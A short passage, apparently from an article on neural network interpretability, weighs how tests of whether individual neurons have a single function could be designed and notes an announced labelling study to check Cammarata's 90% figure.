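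The proposed tests would be most informative if the descriptions were fixed in advance and the contrasting examples were closer to the described text than random text is. They would still not settle how many jobs a neuron has, because two researchers can agree on every activation and effect but disagree about whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one thing. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%, and the result will depend on how the study defines a job.
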